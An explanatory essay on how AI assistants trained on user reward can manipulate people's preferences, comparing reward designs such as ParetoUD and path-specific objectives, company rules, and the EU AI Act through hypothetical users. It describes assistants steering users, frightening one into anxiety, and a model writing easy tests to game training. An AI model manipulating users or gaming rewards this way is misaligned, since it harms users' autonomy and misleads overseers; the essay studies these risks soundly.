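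An assistant trained on initial reward is scored only by Derek's preferences on the first day. Those preferences rate a poet's life highly, so the best policy is to encourage him to become a poet and to keep encouraging him. Once he becomes one, his preferences change and he rates every further step at −10, but these new ratings don't count towards the assistant's reward. The assistant isn't rewarded for changing his preferences as such. The change is a side effect of the life he originally wanted.

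Under natural-shifts reward, the best policy is also to encourage Derek, because he would have kept dreaming of poetry if left alone. Myopic reward leads to the same policy. Under final reward, the best policy is to encourage him until the last step and then stop. Presumably his old ambition returns when the encouragement ends, and he looks back with approval on years he hated. Under real-time reward, the best policy is to leave him alone, because the ratings he would give as an unhappy poet count against encouragement. But the same objective led the system to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

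Carroll and colleagues consider it undesirable to encourage Derek, but accept that readers may disagree, and there is a good case for doing so. Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him less happy, and someone who cares about autonomy may think a friend should help him. An assistant that let his ambition fade to keep him content would be rather like Ruth's.

In the other example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, would like to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. His assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and therefore drinks two, the amount he originally wanted. This raises his score from −1 to 0 by his original standard, but drinking two units scores −5 by his new, anxious standard. Optimising initial reward favours frightening him because it counts only the original standard.

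Optimising for initial reward can also stop people from changing when they should be free to. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a person and a robot make soup together, and the person comes to enjoy whatever job they do. At first, the person cares only about the score and delivering dishes. On the far side of the kitchen, they notice that they could easily carry an onion back. Doing so would help the team, but it would also give them a taste for onion work, which has no value under their original preferences. A robot trained on initial reward would therefore do better by blocking their way. Similarly, an assistant that served only Ruth's first ambition might discourage her from spending a week on a hospital ward, in case she changed her mind.

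Companies could update the record of initial preferences every few months, but this wouldn't always help. If the system had kept someone's preferences from changing, that person might confirm the old ones each time.

### When every version has a veto

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to permit influence that nobody could object to. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ is expected to earn if the person in state of mind $\theta$ scores every step. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* (the UD in the name) if

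$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{noop})\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

Every version of the person must consider the policy at least as good as having the system do nothing. From the policies that pass this test, the system picks one that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other passing policy would be better for one version without being worse for another. Under this rule, a maths tutor could change what a pupil enjoys, as long as both the bored version of the pupil and the keen version were glad of the lessons.

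Bob's case shows how little the rule may allow. Over three steps, ordinary Bob scores doing nothing at 30 and seeing one video at $10+10-100=-80$, so he rejects the video. Bob the believer would prefer the video, since he scores it at −100 and doing nothing at −300. But his preference can't override ordinary Bob's objection, so the system must do nothing. The rule also forbids Diana's trainer from ever nudging her, because her numbers are the same as Bob's, and Derek's assistant from encouraging him, because the unhappy poet objects.

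Ruth's assistant couldn't steer her towards teaching, because the Ruth who wants to be a doctor would object. But it might not be able to help her apply to medical school either. A Ruth who had lost interest in medicine would consider years of training worse than staying at her school, and she could veto the help even if the assistant were the only reason that this version of her was possible. The rule could therefore become stricter as systems became more persuasive, because they could bring about more versions of each person. A manipulated version can block help but can't demand more manipulation, because doing nothing always passes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers should reconsider whether to build the system if doing nothing is the only option that passes.

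The rule can also be too permissive. In Charlie's case, it allows the assistant to frighten him into aiming for three units, because every version of Charlie would rather drink two than one. The anxious version suffers from his worry, but his scores include that worry whatever the assistant does, so the rule doesn't count it against frightening him.

Charlie might well object to the method, but people in a DR-MDP score what happens in the world, not the change from one state of mind to another. They can therefore express meta-preferences only indirectly, a limitation that Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. Kanwal and Tran instead treat alignment as a matter of governing how preferences change over time. Mitelut and colleagues propose an agency penalty, and Anderson and colleagues want a well-being mode. Both proposals also go beyond the scores, but each depends on measurements that a system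 could influence.

### Removing the reward for influence

Engineers could try to ensure that a system gains nothing by changing a person, instead of trying to choose the right version of her. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) develop this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* for parts of the world they call *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to say what we want them to be like and that deliberate action can easily damage them. A person's political beliefs might be an example, since it could be unethical even to write down which beliefs a recommender should promote.

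Like Kasirzadeh and Evans, they use a causal influence diagram, here to separate routes to reward that run through a person's preferences from those that run only through the outside world. A *path-specific objective* counts the effects that travel by the outside routes. For the routes through preferences, it substitutes the preferences the person would have had if the system had taken some default action. The score for an action $a$ is

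$$U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

Here $U$ is the total reward, $\pi$ is the policy for later actions, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the course her preferences would have taken after the default action $\bar a$. Even if the system changes her preferences, it is rewarded as if they had followed $Z_{\bar a}$.

At present, Ruth's assistant can raise its score from 6.4, the average if she pursues medicine, to 7.6 by moving her into the school job and causing her to lose her ambition to be a doctor. If she would have kept that ambition under the default action, a path-specific objective would score the school job at 6.0, as if she still wanted to be a doctor. Steering her away from medicine would then lower the assistant's score by 0.4 points instead of raising it by 1.2.

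Farquhar and colleagues first tested path-specific objectives in a small invented world, where an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but somebody is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates its plans as if the person were still in the way, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route.

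If the person falls in for some other reason, however, the same agent takes the short way. The researchers consider this desirable in many cases, since the agent is adapting to a change it did not seek. But when they made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, it could push the person in by accident and then benefit. Likewise, an assistant that accidentally weakened Ruth's ambition might then treat the weaker ambition as a fact about her.

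### What engineers would have to know

To calculate $Z_{\bar a}$, engineers need some way of estimating how a person's preferences would have developed. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three:

- *A policy baseline.* They choose a default policy they trust and simulate how her preferences would develop under it. This is the most principled method, but it requires a good model of the person.
- *A state baseline.* They use a rule for how such preferences usually develop. This requires knowing how people tend to change without the system.
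- *A fixed state.* They record her preferences and assume that these stay the same. This requires a good record and little natural change.

When effects take more than one step, experiments alone can't establish what a path-specific objective requires. They must be combined with assumptions that engineers can build into a simulation but can't easily check in a real person.

Ruth's company would also need a model that represents her ambition separately, because otherwise it couldn't block the route through that ambition. A model that predicts satisfaction directly from conversations has no such route. The company would also have to decide how often to update its fixed record of her ambition. If it kept the record from her first evening, the assistant would keep scoring her life by that ambition even if a week on a ward changed her mind. If it updated the record every evening, the assistant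 would use her new ambition, even if its own earlier conversations had caused the change.

Even a perfect path-specific objective wouldn't stop a system from changing people by accident. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with the news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had used, in which simulated readers become more interested in whatever they see. All three methods slowed the drift in readers' interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% added training time. But the drift continued, and some occurred even when the recommendations were random. An accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like, which in this simulation is enough to change their interests.

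The approach is therefore safe only if preferences are *stable*, meaning that a system which isn't trying to change them is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues say nobody has a general way to prove this. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable because people withstand influences from many directions. But the articles a person finds most interesting may be the ones that would radicalise her. Stability seems doubtful in Ruth's case too. A warm reply to a classroom story might earn reward just because it brightens her evening, and months of such replies could still draw her towards teaching.

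In 2025 a Google DeepMind team that included Farquhar published a test of a related idea on language models. Their method, MONA, trains each step only on its immediate reward and on an overseer's judgement of whether the step is good for the long run. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, but MONA did not, because the first step received no reward for success in the second. This is encouraging evidence that a short horizon can remove a multi-step strategy from a language model. But the experiment was about code, and the method relies on an overseer who can recognise a bad step. Williams and colleagues' vetoing model failed to do this when a chatbot discouraged people from booking a trip.

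### Rules that companies write

A company can also tell its model directly how to treat people. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as her immediate interests, without being paternalistic, and to respect her right to make decisions about her own life. It also asks Claude not to be sycophantic or encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in her genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection", and Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. Anthropic describes flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation as corrosive.

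Ruth's assistant would easily satisfy some of this. Anthropic wants people to come away "feeling better off", and Ruth does. She would also endorse her reliance on the assistant if asked to reflect on it. But Claude is supposed to attend to a user's "final goals", the deeper aims behind a request. Ruth asked about the entrance exam because she wanted to become a doctor, and the assistant worked against that aim. The constitution also treats it as a warning sign of manipulation if a person would be upset to learn how she is being influenced. Ruth would have been upset in the third month but perhaps not two years later, so this test works much better if someone applies it while the influence is going on.

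OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the versions published in 2025, the company told its models not to steer users to pursue their own agenda, and it counted selective emphasis and hiding relevant facts as steering. It also told models to point out pitfalls but let people make their own decisions, and later that year it added guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Selective emphasis describes well what happened to Ruth. The rule against steering would miss most of the influence that worries researchers if OpenAI excused habits that training had rewarded on the grounds that they were not an agenda.

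In both documents, the companies say they want their models to avoid manipulation and unhealthy dependence, and not to run people's lives for them. Anthropic's reference to a trusted friend gives the model more guidance on how to behave, but OpenAI's list of ways to steer people is more useful to an auditor looking for violations. Neither approach settles which of Ruth's ambitions should define her flourishing.

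Anthropic lets businesses that build products on Claude restrict what it discusses if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason. For example, an airline might not want its assistant to talk about the weather. Suppose a chain of schools gives its teachers an assistant and tells it not to discuss careers outside education. This looks like a similar restriction, but an assistant that talks warmly about teaching and won't discuss medicine could influence a teacher like Ruth over time. Anthropic says that businesses should get less benefit of the doubt the more harmful an instruction might be, but this helps only if someone recognises the possible harm.

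A written rule isn't evidence of how a model behaves. Anthropic called its constitution for Claude a crucial part of training, but said that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026). On the web page for *Claude's Constitution*, the company adds that some specialised models don't fully fit the document, and promises to be open about gaps between intended and actual behaviour, for example in the reports that accompany new models. The clearest warning comes from OpenAI, whose Model Spec already included an instruction not to be sycophantic in February 2025, two months before the sycophantic version of GPT-4o reached the public.

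Rules can fail because training also rewards other things. If Ruth's company adopted either document but kept rewarding predicted satisfaction, training would push her assistant towards remarks that raised the score without obviously breaking a rule. For example, the remark about applicants who sit the exam twice breaks no rule about single replies.

### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act goes further than company rules because a regulator can enforce it. Article 5 bans certain manipulative systems, and the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Six months later, regulators gained the power to fine companies that break it up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

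Suppose that Ruth lives in Ireland and complains to a regulator. Article 5(1)(a) would apply only if her case met all of these conditions:

- *An AI system.* Somebody must have put the system on the market, put it into service or used it. This condition is easy to meet.
- *A forbidden technique.* The system must use subliminal techniques that people aren't conscious of, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. Ruth could read everything the assistant wrote, and none of it was false. She would have to argue that its timing and selective warmth were manipulative. "Purposefully" might seem to rule out a technique that nobody planned. But in guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission accepted that a system can learn manipulative techniques without its maker intending it.
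- *Distorted behaviour.* The objective or the effect must be to materially distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. An effect is enough, so Ruth wouldn't have to show that anyone wanted her to stay in teaching. The company would reply that she was very well informed.
- *A different decision.* The influence must lead her to take a decision she would not otherwise have taken. The example assumes that it did, but a real Ruth would find this hard to prove.
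- *Significant harm.* The influence must cause significant harm to her, to another person or to a group, or be reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even if the systems use no manipulative technique. Again, the objective or effect must be to materially distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The provision was meant for groups such as children and people in severe poverty. It probably wouldn't protect a teacher who is tired after a bad week, or the people Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to exploit, if they differed from other users only in being gullible.

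### Harm to someone who is better off

Harm is the hardest condition to meet in Ruth's case. The Commission's guidelines discuss physical, psychological and financial harm, and tell regulators to consider how severe and lasting the harm is and whether it builds up over time. Ruth is in good health and says she is happier. A regulator who relied on her reports would conclude that the assistant did her no psychological harm.

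She might do better with a financial argument. Suppose that qualifying as a doctor would have earned her an extra €1 million over her career, and that trying would have cost €200,000 in fees and lost pay whether or not she succeeded. With a 30% chance of qualifying, the attempt was worth $0.3\times1{,}000{,}000-200{,}000=€100{,}000$ on average. A court might call that loss significant. It would then have to decide whether her greater satisfaction made up for the money, and the Act has no rule for weighing one against the other.

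Ruth could also argue that losing control over her ambition was itself a significant harm. Many philosophers would agree, but the argument doesn't fit the Act well, because any system that meets the other conditions has already impaired someone's ability to decide and changed their decision. If that always counted as significant harm, the separate harm condition would add very little.

Ruth's company could cite an example from the Commission's own guidelines, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people live more healthily and give up habits such as smoking. The Commission doesn't consider the chatbot likely to cause significant harm, because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort of quitting. The company could say the same about the discomfort of giving up an ambition. However, quitting smoking is good for people's lungs whatever they come to want,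 while most of Ruth's gain exists only because the assistant changed what she wanted.

The Act offers least protection against systems that optimise for predicted well-being, because its harm condition may excuse manipulation that leads someone to an outcome she likes, much as a welfarist would. Legislators had a reason to include the condition. The definition of manipulation is disputed, the fines are very large, and regulators could otherwise pursue an app for a well-timed reminder to go for a run. But legislators could instead use a narrower rule, such as requiring companies to disclose what they train long-term assistants to maximise and to test whether those assistants change users' goals. This duty would apply even when users were satisfied, and breaching it could carry a smaller penalty than manipulation.

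### What each remedy would have to measure

Most of these remedies depend on facts that companies don't routinely collect.

| Remedy | What someone would have to measure |
|---|---|
| Initial reward | What a person wanted before she used the system |
| Natural-shifts or constrained reward | How her preferences would have developed without it |
| ParetoUD | How each version of her would score what the system might do |
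| Path-specific objective | Her preferences under the default, and how far they drift once the incentive has gone |
| Company rules | How a model treats people with similar goals over many months |
| Article 5(1)(a) | What she would otherwise have decided, and how much the change harmed her |

Carroll and colleagues outline a way to measure how different versions of a person would score outcomes. Researchers would ask a large and varied group of people to score outcomes, sort these people by state of mind, and track how their states of mind change. To predict what Ruth would think if she lost interest in medicine, they could ask teachers who had once shared her ambition. This works only if people in the same state of mind give the same scores and change in the same ways. It also assumes that researchers can tell which state of mind each person is in, but two teachers who have given up medicine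 may have very little else in common.

The baselines could come from the same kind of randomised trial that would test Ruth's case. Suppose that 50% of people who hope to make a demanding career change would still be pursuing it two years later without Ruth's assistant, and that using the assistant lowers this to 49.5%. Researchers would need about 157,000 such people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with a billion users could find that many, but few outside researchers could. If the effect were ten times larger, about 1,600 in each group would be enough.

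The researchers would have to record people's ambitions before the assistant began to influence them. They should also ask people which ways of changing their minds they would accept. After some people had stopped using the assistant, the researchers should repeat the questions to see whether those people's old ambitions came back. Ruth's company already asks users how satisfied they are with their lives, but it doesn't ask about their ambitions.
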